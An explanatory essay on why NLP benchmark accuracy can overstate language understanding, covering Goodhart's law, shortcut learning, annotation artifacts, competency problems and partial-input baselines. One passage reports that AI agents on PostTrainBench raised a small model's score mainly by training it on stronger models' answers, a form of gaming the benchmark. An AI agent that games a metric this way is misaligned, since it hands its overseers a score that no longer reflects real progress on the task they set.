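# Why high benchmark accuracy can fail to show language understanding in NLP models

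## Benchmarks, accuracy and Goodhart's law

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) compare models using benchmarks, each of which combines a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule. Several of the best-known benchmarks have "understanding" in their name or stated purpose. Models overtook the human scores on two of these between 2019 and 2021. In the same years, researchers kept finding that such models made mistakes when someone reworded a question slightly or changed one word of it. Both findings can be true because a model can answer test items correctly by using a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without using the ability its makers wanted to test.

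### How researchers build a benchmark

In the talk *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, which draws on a paper with George Dahl, Bowman distinguishes a task from a benchmark. A task is an abstract skill, such as answering questions about a text, while a benchmark is a concrete test of that skill, with particular examples in one variety of a language, from one subject area, and one metric. Bowman co-wrote four of the five benchmarks behind most of the early evidence (SNLI, MultiNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE; the fifth is SQuAD).

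The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) tests natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took the premises from an existing collection of photo captions. They paid about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

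The instructions gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the caption doesn't mention the dogs' age or a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. This last label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues point out that a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both sentences refer to the same boat. Tying every pair to a photo removed most of that ambiguity.

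To check the labels, four more people judged about a tenth of the pairs, including every pair in the test set. A label became the "gold" label, which counts as correct, if at least three of the five people chose it. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority, and in 58% all five agreed. The corpus of 570,152 pairs was then split into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 10,000 for the test. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. With three labels in equal shares, guessing gives an accuracy of about a third.

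No caption occurs in more than one part of the dataset, so a model cannot score well just by memorising captions. But the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and the test hypotheses. If they tended to use certain words when writing false sentences, that pattern appears in both sets. NLP researchers call a test set in-distribution when its items were collected in the same way as the training items, so that both share the same regularities. All five benchmarks began with test sets mainly of this kind.

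To build the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), a reading comprehension benchmark, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write up to five questions on each. Workers highlighted the answer to each question, which had to be a stretch of text in the paragraph. One passage describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" To answer "gravity", a reader has to find the phrase and understand that "under" indicates a cause rather than a place.

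Since a system can pick a span that is nearly right, SQuAD has two scores. Exact match counts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer given by a person. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave). If the reference is "gravity" and the model answers "under gravity", exact match is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3.

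Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to keep workers from copying the text into their questions by telling them to use their own words and disabling copy and paste. A word-overlap baseline reached an F1 of only 20%, against 51.0% for their best model and 86.8% for people, so overlap alone was not enough to do well. The model did worse the more the grammar of a question differed from that of the sentence holding the answer, while people showed no such decline.

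### The benchmarks and the human scores

SQuAD's first version has 107,785 questions on 536 articles. The second adds 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), so a system can no longer assume that every question has an answer in the text. For version 1.1, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives a human score of 82.3 on exact match and 91.2 on F1, and this F1 is several points higher than the one in the original paper.

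Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* because they were dissatisfied with SNLI. They objected that its captions describe only visible scenes, so time, belief and possibility rarely come up, and that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy. They collected 433,000 sentence pairs in much the same way from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Five genres appear in both the training set and a "matched" test set, while the other five appear only in a "mismatched" test set.

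ESIM, a neural network close to the best on SNLI at the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on it. When Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on MultiNLI instead, it scored 72.3% on the matched test set, which has the same genres as the training data, and 72.1% on the mismatched set, which has new ones. But it scored only 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below the version trained on SNLI. Differences between the datasets may explain some of that drop, since SNLI's captions are often fragments and follow their own convention about what the two sentences refer to. Still, much of the 86.7% reflected skill specific to SNLI.

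GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines nine tasks built on existing datasets, including MultiNLI and a recast version of SQuAD, into one benchmark. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed it to reward models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another, so they included tasks with little training data. A model's overall score is its average across the tasks. Developers send predictions to a server that holds the test labels, and a public leaderboard ranks the results.

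Models passed the estimated human score on GLUE in little more than a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put that score at 87.1, the average for non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The best model on 24 May 2019 scored 83.9. By early July a model had reached 88.4, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE*, the paper that introduced GLUE's successor of that name. The new benchmark kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six, including yes/no questions on a passage, cause and effect, and word senses. Wang and colleagues found a gap of nearly 20 points between people and their best baseline, a system built on BERT (Google's 2018 language model), and believed it would be hard to close. Models closed it in less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), published that March, lists Microsoft's model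 DeBERTa in first place, half a point above the human average.

| Benchmark | Date | Best model score | Human estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | launch, 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | Nangia and Bowman |
| GLUE | 24 May 2019 | 83.9 | 87.1 | Nangia and Bowman |
| GLUE | early July 2019 | 88.4 | 87.1 | Wang and colleagues (2019) |
| SuperGLUE | launch, May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | Wang and colleagues (2019) |
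| SuperGLUE | by March 2021 | 90.3 | 89.8 | *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* |

*DeBERTa* (2020) calls the result a milestone but immediately adds that the model is "by no means" at the level of human understanding.

The human scores are also less reliable than they appear. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that they come from majority votes among several annotators, so they don't measure how well a typical person does. For one task, Recognizing Textual Entailment, five workers voted on each item in a random sample of 100, and only workers who had scored at or above the median in training took part. A human score of 93.6% on 100 items has a sampling error of about five points either way. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the error, but a half-point difference is still weak evidence for a claim.

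GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of NLI pairs, written by experts and sorted by linguistic phenomenon, which does not count towards the average. It is scored with a correlation, where random guessing earns about 0 and a perfect score is 1. While the best models were passing people on the GLUE average, they scored only 0.42 on the diagnostic set, compared with 0.80 for people, and were near or below chance on some phenomena.

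### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for what can go wrong when everybody competes on one number, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

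Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, proposed what became known as Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention the law. He originally stated that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A first-person account under Goodhart's name, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

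The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), is about audits of British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry from an open-scholarship group, notes that the sentence concerned examination performance. According to McIntyre (2000), Strathern modelled it on a 1996 restatement by Keith Hoskin. Exams are a closer parallel to benchmarks than money is, because pupils drilled for an exam can do well on it and know little more of the subject.

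In NLP the measure is accuracy on a test set, or an average such as the GLUE score, and people read it as a sign of language understanding. The target is first place on the leaderboard. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to get more training items right using whatever regularities help. Researchers then keep the designs that raise the score and drop the rest. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling observed that a record score on a common dataset "all but ensures paper acceptance", while people who build datasets have a much harder time with reviewers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE became the field's general marker of progress.

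SuperGLUE was intended to be a "hard-to-game" measure. Its test labels were kept private, and each user could make only two submissions a day and six a month. These restrictions make it difficult to tune a system to the test answers by trial and error. But they don't stop a model from exploiting a regularity that appears in both the training and test sets, because the model can learn it from the training set.

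How well Goodhart's law fits benchmarks is open to some doubt. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities and not spurious ones. In his example, wedding ring sales may predict births quite well, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. With a dataset like SNLI, the link between score and understanding may have been weak from the start, because the workers' habits were in the data before anyone competed on it. Competition would then have exposed the weakness more than caused it. Later writers have distinguished several forms of the law, which do not all apply equally well to benchmarks.

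### What "understanding" means in this literature

Few researchers who test models this way try to settle what understanding is. Heinzerling explicitly stays out of the debate over the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. These researchers judge understanding by behaviour, so a model's answers should follow the meaning when the wording changes. In the earlier pair about the dogs, replacing "There are animals outdoors" with "Some animals are outside" should leave the answer as entailment, while replacing it with "There are no animals outdoors" should change the answer to contradiction.

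Heinzerling compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. To catch a model doing the same, he proposed that developers report the share of predictions that stay the same across versions of an item with the same meaning. That share is not enough by itself, because a model that answers "entailment" to everything would score 100%. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a SuperGLUE diagnostic for gender bias, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when a pronoun changes gender. Their baselines were almost perfectly consistent because they were more or less guessing. A test of understanding in this sense therefore also needs to measure accuracy and include edits that should change the answer.

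Repeated errors on slight variants of items a model has just answered correctly are stronger evidence that it lacks understanding than a single error, since people misread things too. Bowman argues that a good benchmark score should imply robust performance on the task in the same subject area. This requirement is one part of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure.

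### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Most of the early evidence comes from fine-tuned models, and most of the recent evidence comes from prompted ones. Both start as a model trained on a large body of text. Developers fine-tune this model by training it further on the benchmark's own training set. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, with a simple classifier on top, going through that task's training items up to ten times. Each resulting model can do only one task in one format.

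A prompted model is not fine-tuned for the task, so its parameters do not change. It receives an instruction in ordinary words, perhaps with a few solved examples, and answers from what it learned in general training. In this respect it is closer to the people in Nangia and Bowman's study, who had 20 examples per task, than to a model fine-tuned on the 392,702 training examples in MultiNLI. Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT on small amounts of data to imitate the human setting, and concluded that classifying sentences from few examples was still hard for such models.

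Fine-tuned and prompted models are exposed to different shortcuts. A model fine-tuned on SNLI sees hundreds of thousands of examples and can pick up the habits of the workers who wrote them, so its failures on reworded items may result from that training. A prompted model has not been deliberately trained in this way, but its general training text may include the test items or near copies of them, which NLP researchers call contamination. A prompted model from 2026 therefore may not share a weakness found in fine-tuned BERT in 2019, and its high scores call for different checks.

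For prompted models, developers replaced GLUE and SuperGLUE with tests such as MMLU (2020), which has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K (2021), a set of mathematical word problems. As scores on those tests approached the maximum, developers added harder ones in science, mathematics and programming. Most of these tests measure knowledge and problem-solving more than understanding of what a sentence means. Researchers still use older datasets to test that understanding. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, used the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI to test large language models on inference.

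## Why accuracy can rise without understanding: the theory

People who say that Goodhart's law applies to a benchmark may mean any of three things. The score may have been a poor proxy for understanding from the start. It may have been a fair proxy until developers competed on it, which favoured the models that best exploited the gap between the score and the ability. Or test items may have leaked into the training data, which is called contamination. All three can be true of one benchmark, but each claim needs its own evidence and each problem its own fix. For example, new test items written by the same workers under the same instructions would avoid contamination but would not make the score a better proxy for understanding.

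### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish a goal G, which somebody cares about but cannot observe, from a metric M, which that person uses instead. For a benchmark, G is understanding and M is accuracy. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising M makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. By this definition, a score that was a poor proxy before anybody optimised it is not yet a case of Goodhart's law.

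The simplest variant is regressional. If the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, then choosing the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's G is usually lower than its M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Such luck matters little on a large test set. A model whose long-run accuracy on SNLI-style items is 90% will usually score within 0.6 percentage points of that on 10,000 items, and even the luckiest of many such models would gain only about one point.

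Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a metric that depends on both the goal and another cause that nobody took into account. In a benchmark, that cause could be a model's skill at using a shortcut. Developers who keep the highest-scoring models then select for this skill as well as for understanding. Unlike an advantage from luck, the advantage from a shortcut recurs on every new sample of items collected in the same way.

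In the extremal variant, the relationship between metric and goal holds in the range where people first observed it but fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the relationship between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up. Something similar could happen to an NLI benchmark if early gains came from better handling of sentences and later ones mostly from the quirks of the dataset. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures often happen with little or no warning.

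Causal effects arise when somebody intervenes. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the metric without teaching them anything, and a developer who trains on test items does much the same to a benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant also consider a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but a pupil's score on one will then probably predict the other less accurately.

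The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer who wants a publication or first place on a leaderboard has a similar incentive, though most ways of acting on it are not cheating. Knowingly training on the test items would be adversarial, but a developer can do the same damage by accident if a web crawl includes them.

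The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The first objection applies to benchmarks too, since nearly everything competing developers do could count as adversarial. The variants are still useful for working out what evidence each claim needs.

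| Claim about a benchmark | Closest variants | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The score was a poor proxy from the start | None yet, but it supplies the extra cause X | A rule that cannot involve understanding scores well above chance on the original data |
| Selection favoured models that exploit the gap | Regressional and extremal; adversarial if developers' goals differ | The gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on an independent test of the ability widens as developers compete |
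| Test items leaked into training | Causal; adversarial if deliberate | Copies of items in the training data, or higher scores on published items than on new ones of equal difficulty |

Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. A model's failure on reworded questions does not alone show whether competition made the problem worse. A new test set collected in the same way would show whether developers had tuned their models to the old items, but not whether both sets share a shortcut.

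El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Long tails, which make very large discrepancies more likely, favour Goodhart's law. For a benchmark, the weak form would mean that the last few points of accuracy bring no more understanding. To establish the strong form, researchers would have to show that understanding declined on an independent test as benchmark accuracy rose.

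### Why a test set like the training set misses shortcuts

Testing a model on items that were not in its training set doesn't catch a shortcut that also works on the new items. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy example. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

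At least three rules solve the original task. A network can classify the images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules like these by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others overfit, meaning they work on the training data but fail on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data collected differently, where the intended rule still works.

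An in-distribution test can therefore catch overfitting but not shortcuts. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of the items that a group of workers writes, it will score about 90% on both the training set and any test set drawn at random from the same workers' output. A larger test set measures that score more precisely but does not lower it. If a shortcut and the intended rule agree on every item the workers write, testing on more of those items cannot distinguish the two.

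Nothing in the star and moon pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's design, its training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. A convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it treats all parts of a picture alike. The usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Bihani and Rayz (2024) report in a short survey, *Learning Shortcuts*, that language models pick up shortcuts mostly early in training. The loss falls quickly at that stage while the model concentrates on the most common words, and many of the shortcuts involve those words.

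Geirhos and colleagues take a rule from animal psychology, where researchers have often mistaken shortcuts for high-level abilities. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint. The rule is not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut is enough to explain the result. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims understanding. A model could still have the ability and use a shortcut as well, and Geirhos and colleagues say that deep networks can acquire high-level abilities.

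They recommend out-of-distribution tests, whose items differ systematically from the training data. They say a good test has a clear shift in the data, a well-defined correct solution, and items on which most current models struggle. The last condition saves effort, but researchers who choose items because models struggle with them cannot use the results to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

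In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) makes a similar case about language benchmarks. He calls the standard procedure of the time PAID, for "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed". Developers pretrained a model on any amount of text, fine-tuned it on a benchmark and tested it on items from the same source.

His example is the word "not" in NLI. A worker who has to contradict "The man is sleeping" can write "The man is not sleeping". Workers have much less reason to use "not" in a sentence that the premise entails, so the word comes to predict contradiction. A model that relies on this link will score well on the test set, but it will also label "The man is awake" and "The man is not sleeping" as a contradiction, even though the first sentence entails the second.

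The "pretraining-agnostic" part of the name refers to a different weakness of leaderboards, which rank models without regard to how much text they were trained on. Linzen estimates that BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and T5, a later Google model, from about 130 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, although the two differ mainly in scale. Linzen wants models that learn language as efficiently as people do, and such a gain is little evidence of progress toward that goal. Needing so much text is weaker evidence against understanding, because a model that needed a thousand times more text than a child might still understand what it had learned.

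Linzen proposed that benchmarks should provide only a test set, so that developers would have to use other data to teach models the task, and that experts should write items that simple heuristics cannot solve. Prompted models now mostly learn tasks from other data, so the in-distribution argument applies less strongly to them.

Accuracy can also rise without understanding if developers train a model on data that resembles the benchmark. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42, a researcher who builds datasets, lists synthetic training data and reinforcement learning among the ways developers can now raise scores. shash42 argues that a benchmark in effect measures the simplest way to improve its score. Many multiple-choice tests have artificially added wrong options, so a model can pick out the right one even if it has neither seen the question nor memorised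 the answer.

A more recent example in the post is PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can automate AI research. Each agent has ten hours and one processor to improve a small language model. In most runs, the two best agents at the time of writing, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, trained the small model on answers from stronger models. This raises the score but doesn't help a laboratory whose own model is already the strongest. The post also argues that a shortcut can do harm even if current models don't use it, because once a benchmark becomes a measure of progress, developers will look for the easiest gains and training will select for them. Finding a shortcut in a dataset does not by itself confirm this prediction.

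### Competency problems

Neither Linzen nor Geirhos and colleagues specify which patterns in a dataset count as shortcuts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the deliberately strict view that all simple patterns do. They assume that in a language understanding task no single feature, usually the presence of a word, should carry any information about the label. In symbols, p(y | xᵢ) = 1/k for every label y and every feature xᵢ, where k is the number of labels. Whatever word an item contains, each label should have a probability of one half in a task with two labels and one third in NLI, which has three. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this assumption a competency problem.

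Gardner and colleagues illustrate the assumption with the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word occurs more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, and a company that only wants to sort reviews has good reason to use that correlation. But a competent speaker knows that a reviewer can negate the word or use it sarcastically, and does not judge a review by that word alone. For Gardner and colleagues, the correlation reflects which words reviewers like to use. It is little evidence of whether a model can combine words into a meaning.

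Real datasets depart from this assumption, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as rejection sampling. Imagine a person who draws sentences from an unbiased source, where half of those with "amazing" are positive and half negative. Whenever a negative one comes up, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. If r is 0.5, then out of 50 positive and 50 negative sentences with the word, the person keeps 50 and about 25, so two thirds of what remains is positive. The replacements pass through the same filter and do not change the ratio. In general the positive share is

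p(positive | "amazing") = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r),

which is one half when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that anybody builds a dataset this way. They use the model because its outcome resembles the biases that researchers have found in real datasets.

The formula does not include the number of items, so collecting more data by the same procedure does not change the bias. Hiring more workers helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out. It helps less if they have similar habits, for instance because they all read the same instructions, as SNLI's workers did.

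To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share that the competency assumption predicts. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, and z is the observed deviation as a multiple of that size.

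For example, in a dataset with three labels, a third of the items containing an invented word would be expected to be contradictions, but half are. If the word occurs 1,000 times, the denominator is √(0.222/1,000), or about 0.015, and z is 0.167/0.015, or about 11. If it occurs only 10 times, z is about 1, which could easily be chance, though the formula is only a rough approximation with so few items. The table adds a second invented word, whose share of contradictions is also above a third, but by much less.

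| Occurrences | z if 50% are contradictions | z if 35% are contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 35.4 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 111.8 | 11.2 |

SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and with that many tests some words will look biased by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, giving a threshold z-score of about 5. A word that appears with one label 50% of the time would cross this threshold after roughly 200 occurrences, and a word that does so 35% of the time would cross it after roughly 20,000. This is why larger datasets show more artifacts even when the workers' habits stay the same, and why the test flagged common words such as "for" and "to" in SNLI.

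A high z means that a word is almost certainly associated with a label, but the association may be small. If 35% of the examples containing a word are labeled "contradiction", then answering "contradiction" whenever it appears will be right 35% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Weak cues might still add up, so Gardner and colleagues tested whether models respond to the high-z words. They gave a fine-tuned model a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then swapped the two, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to a label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. A model fine-tuned on SNLI assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for its high-z words than for its low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On Recognizing Textual Entailment, which has about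 a hundredth as much data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, nobody writes one-word premises, and a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence. They also chose the groups by z alone, so the comparison cannot separate the influence of common words weakly associated with a label from that of words strongly associated with one. The comparison does show that these fine-tuned models had learned some of the dataset's word statistics.

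Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues prove that editing the items in a biased dataset removes single-word bias only if the edits change the label about half of the time (or, impractically, flip every feature of every item). In edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median rate of label change per word was 43%, and almost all of the words were unbiased. In edited film reviews from the IMDb dataset, every edit changed the label, and the word statistics looked no better than before. An editor who turns a positive review into a negative one may replace "amazing" with "terrible", which leaves each word attached to its usual label. Gardner and colleagues treat their theoretical result as a guideline, since no human editing satisfies their assumptions.

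### What balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything goes too far. They illustrate the first problem with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency assumption perfectly. Yet a model can memorise the four pairs without learning what any word means. It will label "not very good" positive because that phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own.

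To block this, the dataset's builder would have to balance pairs of words as well, so that half of the texts containing "not good" were labeled positive. But "not good" is negative because of what it means, so balancing the pairs would remove what the model is supposed to learn. If the builder balanced every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, the texts would contain no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning.

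They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. Writers leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill it in with likely assumptions. A sensible reader asked in 2022 who the president of the U.S. was would have said Joe Biden. The right answer would be different if the context were 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*, but the default is useful when no such context is given. A model trained on data in which nothing has a default would lack this kind of knowledge.

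Most of this objection concerns training data. A test set in which "amazing" is negative as often as positive doesn't remove knowledge from a model; it only ensures that the word alone is not enough to determine the answer. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for evaluation and only "presumably" for training, while Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend large test sets in place of large training sets. Much of the case for balanced tests therefore still holds despite Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about defaults, especially for prompted models. However, balanced tests contain far more negation and sarcasm than ordinary text, so a model that relies on sensible defaults will do worse on them than it would in use.

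Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise, but they would put more effort into training data with richer contexts, such as negation and metaphor, and into letting models decline to answer. They gave a fine-tuned sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. One example cannot show how common such errors are, but it illustrates how forcing a model to choose between two labels rewards it for using whatever cue is available.

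### Which correlations are spurious?

Much of this disagreement is about what "spurious" means. Schwartz and Stanovsky find three definitions in the literature. Some researchers mean a correlation that exists for no good reason, such as the one between "cat" and the contradiction label in SNLI. Others mean a correlation that fails in new contexts, and Gardner and colleagues mean any correlation between a single word and a label. The correlation between "amazing" and positive sentiment is spurious by the third definition but clearly not by the first.

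*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two properties that the competency assumption treats as one. A word is uninformative if its presence doesn't change the odds of any label. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word wouldn't change the label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that either property can hold without the other.

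Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 70% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment, even though changing "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious" leaves the sentence positive. This correlation is an artifact in the usual sense, and it could easily reverse among reviewers with other tastes.

"Delicious" is informative for a different reason. Suppose nine in ten sentences of either sentiment contain no negation. Then 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive, because people seldom write "wasn't delicious". Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations to bias and priming in the people who create the data, an explanation Eisenstein considers too narrow. The adjective and the negation would both stop predicting the label only if reviewers wrote "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was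 delicious" in positive reviews, and "wasn't delicious" as often as "was disappointing" in negative ones. Even then, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment, so the label would still depend on the word.

A high z-statistic is therefore a reason to examine a word, not proof that it is an artifact. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. For example, statistics alone will not show that changing the actors' names in a film review should leave its sentiment the same, even if some actors do appear in better films.

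The word "not" in NLI, one of the cases that first drew attention to artifacts, is hard to classify under either criterion. It predicts contradiction, like an artifact, but inserting it into a sentence often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this kind, on which the label depends, are more common in NLP tasks than purely irrelevant ones. A model has to use them in combination with the rest of the text.

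Researchers therefore need different tests for the two kinds of feature. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip it. An invariance test suits "pizza" or an actor's name. To run a sensitivity test for "not", a researcher can keep the hypothesis "The man is not sleeping" and change the premise from "The man is awake" to "The man is asleep". The correct label changes from entailment to contradiction, but a model that relies on "not" alone predicts contradiction both times.

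## Tests that hide part of the question

One way to find a shortcut is to remove the part of each item that a reader would need and check whether a model can still answer. In NLI, researchers usually hide the premise. Nobody can say whether "A man is asleep" follows from a sentence they have not read, so a model given only the hypotheses should do no better than always giving the most common label. If it does much better, some rule that ignores the premise must predict the labels. Researchers call a model given only part of each item a partial-input baseline. They usually train it on the reduced items as well as testing it on them, to give it the best chance of finding such a rule.

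### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) applied this test to SNLI and MultiNLI. The study trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs, on hypotheses and labels alone. The classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

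The researchers then looked for the words that gave the labels away. For each word and label (or "class") they computed the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ],

which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Suppose a word occurs in 300 hypotheses and 240 of them are contradictions. Its share of contradictions is 0.8 where a third would be expected, so its PMI is log 2.4, or about 0.88 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would rank higher, at log 3 or 1.10. To keep such rare words off the list, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. This lowers the first word's PMI to about 0.53 and the second's to about 0.02.

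The words at the top of the list suggest how workers wrote three sentences per caption quickly.

| Label | Words that point to it | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace "dog" or "guitar" with a more general word, or an exact number with a vague one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail or reason that the caption doesn't mention |
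| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the caption, name an activity that rules it out, or swap the dog for a cat |

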